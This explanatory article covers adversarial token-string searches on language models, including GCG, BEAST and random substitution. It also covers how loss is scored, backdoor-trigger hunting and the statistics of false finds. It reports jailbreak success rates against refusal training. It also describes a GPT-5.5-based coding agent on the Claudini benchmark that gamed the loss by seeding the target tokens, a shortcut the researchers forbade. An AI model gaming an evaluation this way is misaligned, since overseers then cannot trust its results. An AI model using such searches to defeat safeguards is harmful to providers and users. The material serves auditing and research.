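# Probing a language model with thousands of adversarial token strings to learn what influences its output

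## What the method measures

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Small changes to the text can change those likelihoods greatly, and people often cannot guess which changes will do so. One way to find them is to have a program add thousands of short strings to a prompt, one at a time, measure how much each one changes the model's output, and keep the strings with the largest effect. Many of these strings look like nonsense. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) brings together more than 15 algorithms for this kind of search. Security researchers use them to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others use the same algorithms to audit models for unsafe behaviour and memorised text, or to study how models work inside.

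The search tests candidate strings to find ones that change the probability of a target output. The baseline is the model's output on the same prompt without the candidate string. The search ranks candidates by a score, usually the log-probability of the target output or the rate at which it appears.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. The way text is split can affect the output in unexpected ways. For example, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answered a question about "TheNitrome" with a remark about curry, but gave a more sensible reply when the questioner put a space after "The".

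For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a number called a logit. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain, a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So the answer on a user's screen is one draw from many possible answers.

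The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Each extra token can only lower the total, so the log-probabilities of a short answer and a long one can't be compared directly. The comparison with the baseline avoids this problem because the target output stays the same.

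A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can feed in the target output and read off the probability the model gave to each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. The tester does not have to wait for the model to produce the output, so this gives a usable number even for an output that would appear once in a million samples.

A model can output yes as "Yes", "Yes" with a leading space, or "Yes" with a full stop. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how models revise their decisions, adds up the probabilities of several such variants and does the same for "No". Some variants begin with the same tokens, so the sum counts part of the probability twice, and the paper treats it as a relative score rather than a true probability.

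### The change from the baseline

The quantity of interest is a difference:

effect of a string = score with the string − score without it

Suppose the prompt asks for a European capital in one word, and the target output is "Lisbon". The model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.02 at baseline, 0.04 with string A added, and 0.20 with string B added. The table shows these invented figures on two scales. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

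| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02 | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | | |
| With string A | 0.04 | 1 to 24 | −3.18 | +0.02 | +0.71 |
| With string B | 0.20 | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | +0.18 | +2.51 |

String B has a larger effect than string A on both scales. For one prompt and one target, the two scales always rank strings the same way, since log-odds rise whenever probability rises. The choice of scale starts to matter when a tester averages over many prompts or compares prompts with different baselines. If "Lisbon" had started at 0.50, string A's log-odds shift of +0.71 would have raised it to 0.67, a gain of 17 percentage points. String B produced about the same gain from a baseline of 0.02. A tester who looked only at raw differences would conclude that the two strings were equally strong.

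*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal activations, points out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Log-odds avoid this problem. Let z be the target token's logit and S the sum of the exponentiated logits of all the other tokens. The target's odds are exp(z)/S, so its log-odds are z − ln S. If a string raises the target's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the log-odds rise by the same amount as the logit, whatever the baseline was.

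The distortion is worst near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of an answer whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. This is an increase of less than one percentage point, and the log-probability rises by only 0.01, but the logit has to rise by 9.22. At low probabilities, log-probability and log-odds change by nearly the same amount. Strings A and B, for example, change the log-probability of "Lisbon" by 0.69 and 2.30, and its log-odds by about as much. Many searches start from a very unlikely target output, where log-probability works well enough.

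Log-odds can also be misleading. A string that raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million adds 4.6 to the answer's log-odds, far more than string B did, but no user would notice the change. A report of a string's effect should therefore include the probabilities as well.

A higher score also doesn't show that the string affected the target specifically. String B might have raised the probability of every capital city, or it might have disrupted the model in general, shifting probability from the favourite answers to the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar problem in their own experiments, where general damage to the model can look like a gain for one answer over another. They advise checking the individual answers behind any difference. In the Lisbon case, that means also checking "Madrid" and "Paris", and comparing String B's effect with that of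 a random string of the same length.

### Three questions about influence

"What influences the output?" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

In the most everyday sense, influence is the effect of words already in the prompt, such as whether the answer "Lisbon" depends on the word "European". A tester checks this by removing or replacing the word. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random subsets of the text supplied with a question and fits a simple model that predicts the log-odds of the original answer from what remains. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each word with words of similar meaning. It then compares many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the altered one, because answers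 to the same prompt already differ by chance. In one illustration, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

The method searches for strings that, if added to the prompt, would change the model's answer the most. There are far too many possible strings to test them all. The results show what the model can be made to do, but little about why it gave its usual answer to the usual prompt, because the strings found may never occur in ordinary use.

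The third meaning is the search for a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into the model so that only a particular input, the trigger, brings it out. The tester may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and so has no obvious target output to score. Finding a string with a huge effect does not prove that there is a backdoor, either. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one model, placing a single ordinary word in front of the second sentence turned 99.43% of the "follows" cases into "contradicts". Nobody had planted this trigger; the word was strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and the model had learned the shortcut. To test whether a search can find real backdoors, researchers plant some themselves and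 check whether the search recovers them.

### What a tester can see

These measurements depend on the tester's access to the model. Access is usually labelled white-box, grey-box or black-box, but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says a grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and system prompts but not the weights. For measuring a string's effect, these labels are less useful than knowing which numbers the tester can read.

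A tester who has the model's weights can read every token's probability for any prompt, as well as the activations inside the model. The tester can also compute the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the score changes when the model's numerical input changes slightly. Using the gradient to choose which tokens to try makes the search much faster. A tester does not always need a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an arrangement in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

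Some commercial services return output probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (a particular model from a particular provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. These endpoints listed only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. If the target output is missing from the list, the tester learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. Using that lowest value as the baseline makes a string's effect look smaller than it is.

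The reported log-probabilities also vary when the input stays the same. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages, partly because a server processes many users' requests together and partly because successive requests can go to different hardware. A tester therefore has to measure the baseline several times. The baseline can also go out of date. The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced.

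When the model returns only text, the score is the rate at which its outputs show the behaviour in question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a prompt. The tester estimates it by sampling many outputs and counting, which takes far more samples. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a difference, the tester needs roughly 50 samples of each to distinguish string B's 0.20 from the baseline of 0.02, and about 1,100 of each to distinguish string A's 0.04 from the baseline. A tester who tries thousands of strings this way will therefore mostly detect the large effects.

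When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, the token probabilities right after the prompt apply to the reasoning, not to the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reads token probabilities from models that do not reason this way and asks reasoning models to state a probability in words. That stated probability is itself output, so it may not match how often the model would give the answer.

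How much access an audit needs is debated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, which has the advantage of testing the system as it behaves in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that a rigorous audit requires more. These positions are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

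### Attackers and auditors

An attacker needs only one string that works and doesn't need to know why. The most useful strings work on many prompts and transfer to other models. Wallace and colleagues noted that anyone can then use them, even without access to the target model's weights. An auditor runs the same search to learn about the model before someone else does. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treat an audit as a search for pairs of inputs and outputs that match an unwanted behaviour, such as a harmless-looking prompt that leads to an insult. Auditors often have the weights, which most attackers on a commercial service lack. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study attacks with full knowledge of the system. The auditor still has the harder job, because a failed search shows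 only that this particular search found nothing with the computation allowed.

### A short history

Today's gradient-based searches grew out of work on text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate from a single gradient computation which swap of one character or word would most increase a classifier's error, without testing every swap. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues extended the idea from single inputs to whole datasets, searching for one short token sequence that would push the model towards a chosen output whatever text it was added to.

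*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the search constructively, to find prompts that bring out what a model already knows. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model RoBERTa got 91.4% right with a prompt from the search and 85.2% with one the researchers had written themselves. The prompt from the search contained a string of unrelated words that a person would be unlikely to write.

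*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient. Its main difference from AutoPrompt is that it considers replacements at every position of the string in each round, rather than at one position chosen beforehand. This change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% in a test of whether a search could make a model produce an exact target text.

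## How candidate strings are proposed and scored

A search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible strings of 20 tokens. Changing just one token in a given string can produce about 640,000 different strings, because each of the 20 positions allows 31,999 swaps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 possible strings and 2 million single-token swaps.

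Scoring one string takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt, the string and the target output. At 1,000 forward passes a second, trying every swap of one token would take about 11 minutes, and trying every string would take more than 10^79 years. So every method needs a rule for choosing which strings to test. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes most of these methods as a loop that generates new prompts, then tests them and keeps the best. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the prompts.

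### The token-forcing loss

Researchers usually try to make a loss small rather than a score large. The standard choice is the token-forcing loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target output. If x is the candidate string and the target output consists of the tokens t_1 to t_n, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ_i log p(t_i | prompt, x, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

In the invented example of the European capital, "Lisbon" had a baseline probability of 0.02, which is a loss of 3.91. String B raised the probability to 0.20, which cut the loss to 1.61. The target's probability doubles each time the loss falls by 0.69.

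A tester can also use the loss to decide when to stop. If the software always picks the most likely next token, a setting called greedy decoding, the model is certain to produce the target once the probability of the whole target passes 0.5, which is a loss below 0.69. Every token in the target must then have a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be more likely. Jones and colleagues noted this guarantee and found that the target often appeared at much lower probabilities too.

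The loss measures only the probability of the target's exact wording. If the target output is "Lisbon", a string that makes the model answer "The capital is Lisbon" may get a poor score, although a person would call it a success. Some searches score only the first token of the target, which is simpler but can mislead. If the tokenizer splits "Lisbon" into "Lis" and "bon", a string that raises the probability of "Lis" might be making "Liszt" more likely.

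To find one string that works on many prompts, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over all of them. Their search starts with one prompt and adds the next only when the current string works on all the earlier prompts, which they found more effective than using every prompt from the start. Each added prompt requires more computation, because the model has to process each candidate string once per prompt.

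### Scanning the whole vocabulary

In the most thorough procedure, the tester adds each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary to the prompt in turn, measures the probability of "Lisbon" each time, and keeps the token with the lowest loss. The tester then holds that token fixed and scans the vocabulary again for the next one. Each scan takes 32,000 forward passes, so a string of three tokens takes 96,000 and a string of 20 takes 640,000.

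Each scan gives an exact result, and the tester needs only the probability of the target, not gradients. But the scan picks each token for its effect together with the tokens already chosen. Two tokens that do little separately might have a large effect as a pair, and the scan would miss them. Testing every pair would take about a billion forward passes.

Bhargava and colleagues used scans of this kind, along with greedy coordinate gradient, to measure how far a short prompt can steer a model. They took passages from Wikipedia, put a string of up to 10 tokens in front of each, and tried to make a chosen token the most likely continuation. On the open models Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were most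 likely without the added string. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after they added a string of four tokens or fewer. The percentages are lower bounds, because a better search might have found strings for the remaining cases.

These results also show that a string can make a model produce an output even when that output's baseline probability is very low. A tester who wants to know whether an output is possible therefore has to search for a string that produces it.

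### Random substitution

Random substitution is the simplest procedure to program. It starts with a string of arbitrary tokens, changes one or a few of them at random, and scores the result. If the loss falls, it keeps the change; otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

Suppose "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.020 with the starting string. The program replaces the seventh token and the probability drops to 0.015, so it puts the old token back. It then replaces the twelfth token and the probability rises to 0.023, so it keeps the new token. Over thousands of such steps, the small gains can compound. Twenty accepted changes that each raised the probability by 15% would take it from 0.020 to about 0.33.

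Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, changed a few neighbouring tokens at a time in a string of 25 and kept a change if it raised the log-probability of the target's first token. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and 10 restarts from new random strings, although one start was usually enough. Starting with a string that had already worked on an easier target also helped. Because the search needs only log-probabilities, a tester can run it on a remote model that returns them.

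The drawback is that nothing guides the proposals. If one change in 500 lowers the loss, the search needs about 500 tries for each improvement, and improvements get rarer as the string gets better. The search can also reach a string that no small change improves, even though much better strings exist, and restarts only partly solve this. On commercial services, the log-probabilities also vary from one request to the next, so a search that keeps every apparent improvement will sometimes keep a string that scored better only by chance. This is one of several ways that testing many strings produces false positives.

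### Beam search

A beam search builds the string from left to right and keeps several partial versions at once, so that one poor early choice doesn't ruin the result. The best-known example is BEAST, which Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. With a beam of 15, the search works as follows:

1. The model draws 15 different tokens from its own probabilities for what comes after the prompt. Each becomes the start of a string.
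2. For each of the 15 strings, the model draws 15 possible next tokens in the same way. This gives 225 longer strings.
3. The program scores all 225 and keeps the 15 with the lowest loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the strings reach the chosen length, and returns the best string it has seen.

A 40-token string takes 39 rounds after the first token, so the search scores 39 × 225 = 8,775 candidates. It uses no gradients. Because the model supplies the next tokens, the strings read more like ordinary text than those from most other searches.

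BEAST is fast because it tests few candidates. Sadasivan and colleagues compared it with greedy coordinate gradient on 100 requests that Vicuna-7B, an older open model, mostly refuses. With one minute of computing per request, BEAST got the model to comply with 89% of them, compared with 58% for greedy coordinate gradient. With two minutes, the figures were 96% and 92%, so BEAST's lead shrank from 31 percentage points to 4.

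BEAST can't change a token in the middle of a string. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) ran into this limit in *ADAPT* while searching for text that activates particular features inside a model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to some pattern in the text, such as mentions of magnets. They measured the activation at the last token, so if a feature responds only to the word "foo", a search that can only add to the end will produce "foo foo foo", even though improving the words before a single "foo" might work better. Their method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

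### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) improves a complete string by swapping one token at a time. It resembles random substitution but uses the gradient to pick which swaps to try, so it requires white-box access.

A model can't do arithmetic on words, so it first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. The gradient for a position in the string has one entry for each number in the embedding. The entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. The predicted effect of a swap is

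loss change ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means that corresponding entries are multiplied and the products added up. Suppose the old token has the embedding (1, 0), a possible new token has (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The difference between the embeddings is (−1, 1), so the estimate is

(−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) = −0.8

By this estimate, the swap will cut the loss by 0.8. If "Lisbon" started with a probability of 0.020, that would raise it to about 0.045.

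The estimate takes little compute because the same gradient is used for every token in the vocabulary. The computer runs the model forwards once to get the loss, then works back through it once (a backward pass) to get the gradient. A single matrix multiplication then gives estimates for all 640,000 swaps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes HotFlip's use of this shortcut. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the same formula outside prompt search, to find token swaps in a model's written reasoning that make the text less useful for training another model.

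With the settings that Zou and colleagues published, one round of GCG on a 20-token string works like this:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. For each position, make a shortlist of the 256 tokens with the best predicted effect. This leaves 5,120 of the 640,000 swaps.
3. Pick 512 swaps from the shortlists at random.
4. Run a forward pass for each of the 512 resulting strings to get its true loss.
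5. Adopt the string with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The winner of a round can be worse than the string the round started with, so the loss can rise for a while. This sometimes lets the search leave a dead end, but it also means the last string isn't always the best one.

A candidate's tokens must also stay the same when it is converted to text and tokenized again. The search works on lists of tokens, but a user types text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. If the search puts "Lis" next to "bon", the tokenizer may encode the result as the single token "Lisbon", and the model then receives a different input from the one that was scored. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to convert each candidate to text and back and discard it if the tokens change, unless that would leave no candidates.

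*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) studies searches for text that misleads document-retrieval systems. It helps explain why GCG does better than AutoPrompt, which tests only one position per round. With a 30-token string and a budget of 150 tests, a search that covers every position can try the five most promising tokens at each, while a search confined to one position has to go down to its 150th most promising token. According to the paper, a search limited to one random position can also find no improvement, pick the same position again and repeat the same tests.

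### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in a token's embedding. Swapping tokens replaces the whole embedding at once, and there are no tokens in between. The loss can fall at first as the embedding moves toward that of the new token, then rise again before the embedding gets there.

Imagine moving the old embedding gradually towards the new one, with s running from 0 at the old token to 1 at the new one. Suppose the loss along the way is

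L(s) = 3.91 − 0.8s + 1.2s²

At the start, the loss falls at a rate of 0.8, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.8 for the full swap. The loss does drop to 3.84 a tenth of the way along, but at s = 1 it is 4.31, which is 0.4 higher than at the start. The swap therefore lowers the probability of "Lisbon" from 2% to about 1.3%, whereas the gradient estimate was an increase to 4.5%. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out the squared term.

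Errors of this kind are common. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the predicted ranking of the tokens on GCG's shortlists with their true ranking. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the retrieval experiments of *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, the swap the gradient ranked first was actually the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

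The gradient is still useful despite the low agreement on the shortlist, which contains only tokens with good predictions. Telling these apart is harder than telling them from the rest of the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues found that, among shortlisted tokens, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better predictions were more likely to help. They also found many useful swaps near the bottom of the gradient's ranking, mostly involving punctuation and formatting.

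This is why GCG uses forward passes to compute the true loss for each shortlisted swap and selects the swap with the lowest loss. A bad gradient estimate can waste tests or leave a good token off the shortlist, but it doesn't change the loss measured for a swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with a predicted one, which is faster to obtain. The prediction can be somewhat wrong because the method still selects swaps by their true loss.

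Researchers have also tried to improve the estimate. Li and colleagues penalise tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the error tends to grow with distance. This raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285. Jones and colleagues put several random tokens in the position, compute the gradient at each, and average the gradients. They suggest that the average is less noisy and describes the loss better far from the current token. In their tests, it worked better than the gradient at the current token alone.

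### Counting the evaluations

The table compares how many candidates each of the four procedures scores for one prompt and one target. The string lengths follow the published settings, which differ.

| Procedure | Tokens in the string | Candidates per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary scan | 20 | 32,000 | 20 | 640,000 |
| Random substitution (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 25 | 1 | up to 10,000 per start | up to 10,000 per start |
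| Beam search (BEAST, beam of 15) | 40 | 225 | 39 | 8,775 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 20 | 512 | 500 | 256,000 |

GCG's full run of 500 rounds takes less than half as many forward passes as testing every single-token swap of one string. It also needs 500 gradients, but these add little. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts a gradient as two forward passes, which brings the total to 257,000. The paper prints this as 2.57 million, apparently a slip, since it puts its own method's 240,000 forward passes at 93% of GCG's total.

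These are upper limits, since many programs stop as soon as a string succeeds. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the strings GCG tested were repeats, which would be about 15,000 in a full run. Their version of the search keeps a list of past candidates and favours the tokens with the best predictions. They reported good results with 32,000 evaluations, an eighth of the usual number.

A single run isn't enough to judge what a search can find. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from identical starting strings and got different results, because each round picks its candidates at random. They measured each result against the strongest activation that ordinary text had produced for the same feature. On that scale, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20. Starting from text the model had written gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

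### The Claudini benchmark

Published comparisons of search methods are often unfair, because each paper uses its own targets and budget and may tune its own method more carefully than the others. *Claudini* (2026) gave 33 earlier methods the same test. Each had to find a 15-token string that, with no other prompt, would make a model produce 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random targets have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the test measures only how well the method searches.

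Every method had the same budget of 10^17 arithmetic operations per target. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 25 tokens, that is enough for a little under 300,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses. The researchers removed parts of the methods designed for particular uses, such as penalties for unreadable text, and scored all methods on the token-forcing loss for targets not used to develop them.

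The benchmark also tested whether AI agents could write better search methods. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, the code and results of all 33 methods and asked it to improve on them. It wrote a program, ran it, checked the loss and tried again, for about 100 rounds. For a fair comparison, they also tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, which searches for good settings automatically, giving each method 100 trials.

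The table shows average losses over five open models. Their size implies that they are also averaged per target token. A model that gave 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for all ten target tokens.

| Method | Published settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (BEAST) | 13.58 | |
| Random substitution | 12.33 | |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | |
| Continuous mixtures of tokens (Hu and colleagues) | 4.47 | 6.03 |
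| Greedy coordinate gradient | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, a later variant of greedy coordinate gradient | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| Two best agent-written methods | 1.85 each | |

The two best agent-written methods had a lower average loss than any older method, tuned or not. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.16 per target token, compared with 0.08 for the best tuned older method. At a loss of 1.85, the probability of getting all ten tokens right would still be only about one in 100 million.

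The results differ widely between models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the agent-written methods reached a loss of 0.27, or a typical probability of 0.76 per token, while the best older method reached 2.24. Older methods did best on two of the five models. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG had a loss of 3.05, and the two best agent-written methods had 4.17 and 4.49. On Gemma-2-2B, the method of Hu and colleagues reached 0.27 without tuning. Much of the agents' lead in the average comes from Qwen-2.5-7B. Without that model, the two agent-written methods average 2.14 and 2.25, and the best tuned older method, a version of GCG that carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, averages 2.33.

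Tuning didn't always help. The researchers tuned the older methods only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent worked on three of the five models. Tuning Hu and colleagues' method cut its loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models. Improvements reported elsewhere didn't always carry over to this test. Faster-GCG had needed only an eighth of GCG's evaluations in its developers' experiments, but its average loss here was above 10.

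The poor results for BEAST and random substitution are partly due to the task. BEAST mainly tries tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and ordinary-looking text may be a poor way to force out ten random tokens. Cardoso and colleagues instead tried to activate features that ordinary text also activates, and found GCG and BEAST much closer. GCG won on 56% of the 486 features and BEAST won on the rest. GCG did better on features in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last layers. A combination of the two beat GCG on 70% of the features.

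Most of the agent's progress in *Claudini* also came from combining known parts and adjusting their settings. Its best methods build on the work of Hu and colleagues, who let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single one. Because the weights can change gradually, the search can follow the gradient in small steps. As the model gets more of the target right, the program allows fewer tokens in each mixture, until only one remains at each position. One of the two best agent-written programs added a way of rescaling gradients inside the model, taken from a variant of GCG, and changed how the losses from several parallel starts are combined. It was one of 46 versions that differed only in their settings.

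The few new ideas were mostly ways to make progress again when the loss had stopped falling, such as replacing some tokens at random. The agent also depended heavily on the earlier work. With only GCG and internet access, it reached a best loss of 2.12 on the development targets, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of methods.

Another agent, based on GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. The string could be longer than the target, so the agent started the search from a string that already contained the target tokens. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other method in that comparison, but did not improve the search itself. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left the result out of the main comparison. Similarly, in an audit, a string that contains "Lisbon" may well make the model more likely to answer "Lisbon", so a tester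 who wants to find less obvious influences has to exclude the target's own tokens from the search.

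## What thousands of tests can and cannot establish

A search that tests thousands of strings will find some that look effective only by chance. Suppose a tester wants strings that make a model answer English questions in Portuguese. The model already does this 5% of the time, and none of the 10,000 candidate strings changes that rate. The tester tries each string on 20 prompts, samples one answer per prompt, and keeps every string that gets five or more Portuguese answers.

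### False finds and inflated effects

If the 20 answers are independent, the number of Portuguese answers, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. The table applies the formula to all 10,000 strings.

| Portuguese answers out of 20 | Probability for one string | Expected number of strings |
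|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3585 | 3,585 |
| 1 | 0.3774 | 3,774 |
| 2 | 0.1887 | 1,887 |
| 3 | 0.0596 | 596 |
| 4 | 0.0133 | 133 |
| 5 | 0.00224 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 0.00030 | 3.0 |
| 7 or more | 0.00003 | 0.3 |

The last three rows add up to about 26 useless strings. If the strings' results are also independent of each other, there is a 96% chance that at least one string gets six or more Portuguese answers. The highest-scoring string will therefore usually have a measured rate of at least 30%, six times its true rate.

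Measured rates vary by chance around the true rate, so picking the strings with the highest measured rates favours those whose rates were high by chance. This inflates real effects too. A string with a true rate of 20% gets five or more Portuguese answers only 37% of the time, and in those cases its measured rate averages 29%.

The figure of 26 assumes that each answer has a 5% chance of being in Portuguese, independently of the other answers for the same string. Different strings need not be independent of each other. Every string is tested on the same 20 prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts affects all the results. If the background rate on these prompts were 10%, about 430 useless strings would pass. The tester should therefore measure the baseline on the same prompts, with many samples.

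### Held-out tests

The tester can screen out most false finds by retesting the 26 strings on 20 fresh prompts. Each useless string again has a 0.26% chance of passing, so the expected number of false finds is 26 × 0.0026, or about 0.07. About one such experiment in 15 would still end with a false find. This calculation holds only if the tester fixes the strings and the pass mark before seeing the new results.

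A retest on 20 prompts removes most false finds, but it also loses most of the real ones, since a string with a true rate of 20% would fail it 63% of the time. With 100 fresh prompts and a pass mark of 12, such a string passes 99% of the time, and the expected number of false finds is about 0.1. This retest adds 2,600 answers to the 200,000 from the first round. Raising the first pass mark to 8 out of 20 instead would give about 0.03 false finds without a retest, but it would miss 97% of the strings with a true rate of 20%.

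Scoring by log-probability removes most of the randomness from sampling. If a string raises the log-probability of "Lisbon" on one prompt, its effect on that prompt is real. But it may do nothing on other prompts, so a claim that it works in general also needs a test on held-out prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made a similar check. They had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times and estimated how often each wording would get a harmful answer. They then drew new samples for the wordings with the highest estimates, and the new rates agreed with the estimates.

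A retest also needs random strings as controls, because adding any text can change the answers. A string that passes a retest still may not be the trigger somebody planted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) analyses a public trigger hunt in which the strings found worked about 99% of the time but recovered few of the true triggers.

### What a failed search proves

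Suppose a tester draws 10,000 three-token strings at random and none is a trigger. Let q be the share of all three-token strings that are triggers. The chance that every draw misses is (1 − q)^10,000. This equals 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If triggers made up more than 0.03% of all strings, the test would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one, so 0.03% is the 95% upper bound on their share. When no triggers are found, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of strings tested.

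A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000^3, or about 3.3 × 10^13, three-token strings, and 0.03% of these is about 10 billion. The search could therefore have failed even if there were ten billion triggers. If there were only one, the search would have had about a 3 in 10 billion chance of finding it. Testing 1,000 strings a second, it would take about 520 years to have an even chance of finding it.

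The bound also assumes that the tester would recognise any trigger they tried. If triggers work only half the time, the bound doubles to 0.06%. The bound applies only to strings of random tokens. Ordinary phrases are a tiny share of these, so the test gives almost no evidence about whether any common phrase is a trigger. The tester would have to sample phrases to get a bound for them.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use the same arithmetic to work out how many random inputs are needed to see every kind of output that a model gives reasonably often. If there are N kinds of output, the number of samples has to be at least N and at least

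ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

If each of k kinds of output has a probability of at least p, then ln(k/δ)/p independent random samples keep the chance of missing any of them to at most δ. For p = 0.03% and δ = 5%, one kind takes about 10,000 samples and ten kinds take about 17,700. The formula applies without any knowledge of how the model works, but only if the samples are random and independent.

A guided search such as GCG gives no bound like this. It chooses candidates based on earlier results, so its 256,000 candidates are not a random sample of all strings. Most differ by only a token or so from a string it has already tried. If a trigger works only when all three tokens are right, the gradient may provide no useful guidance, and more rounds may not help. The tester can turn a failed search into a probability only if they know how often the search finds triggers of that kind.

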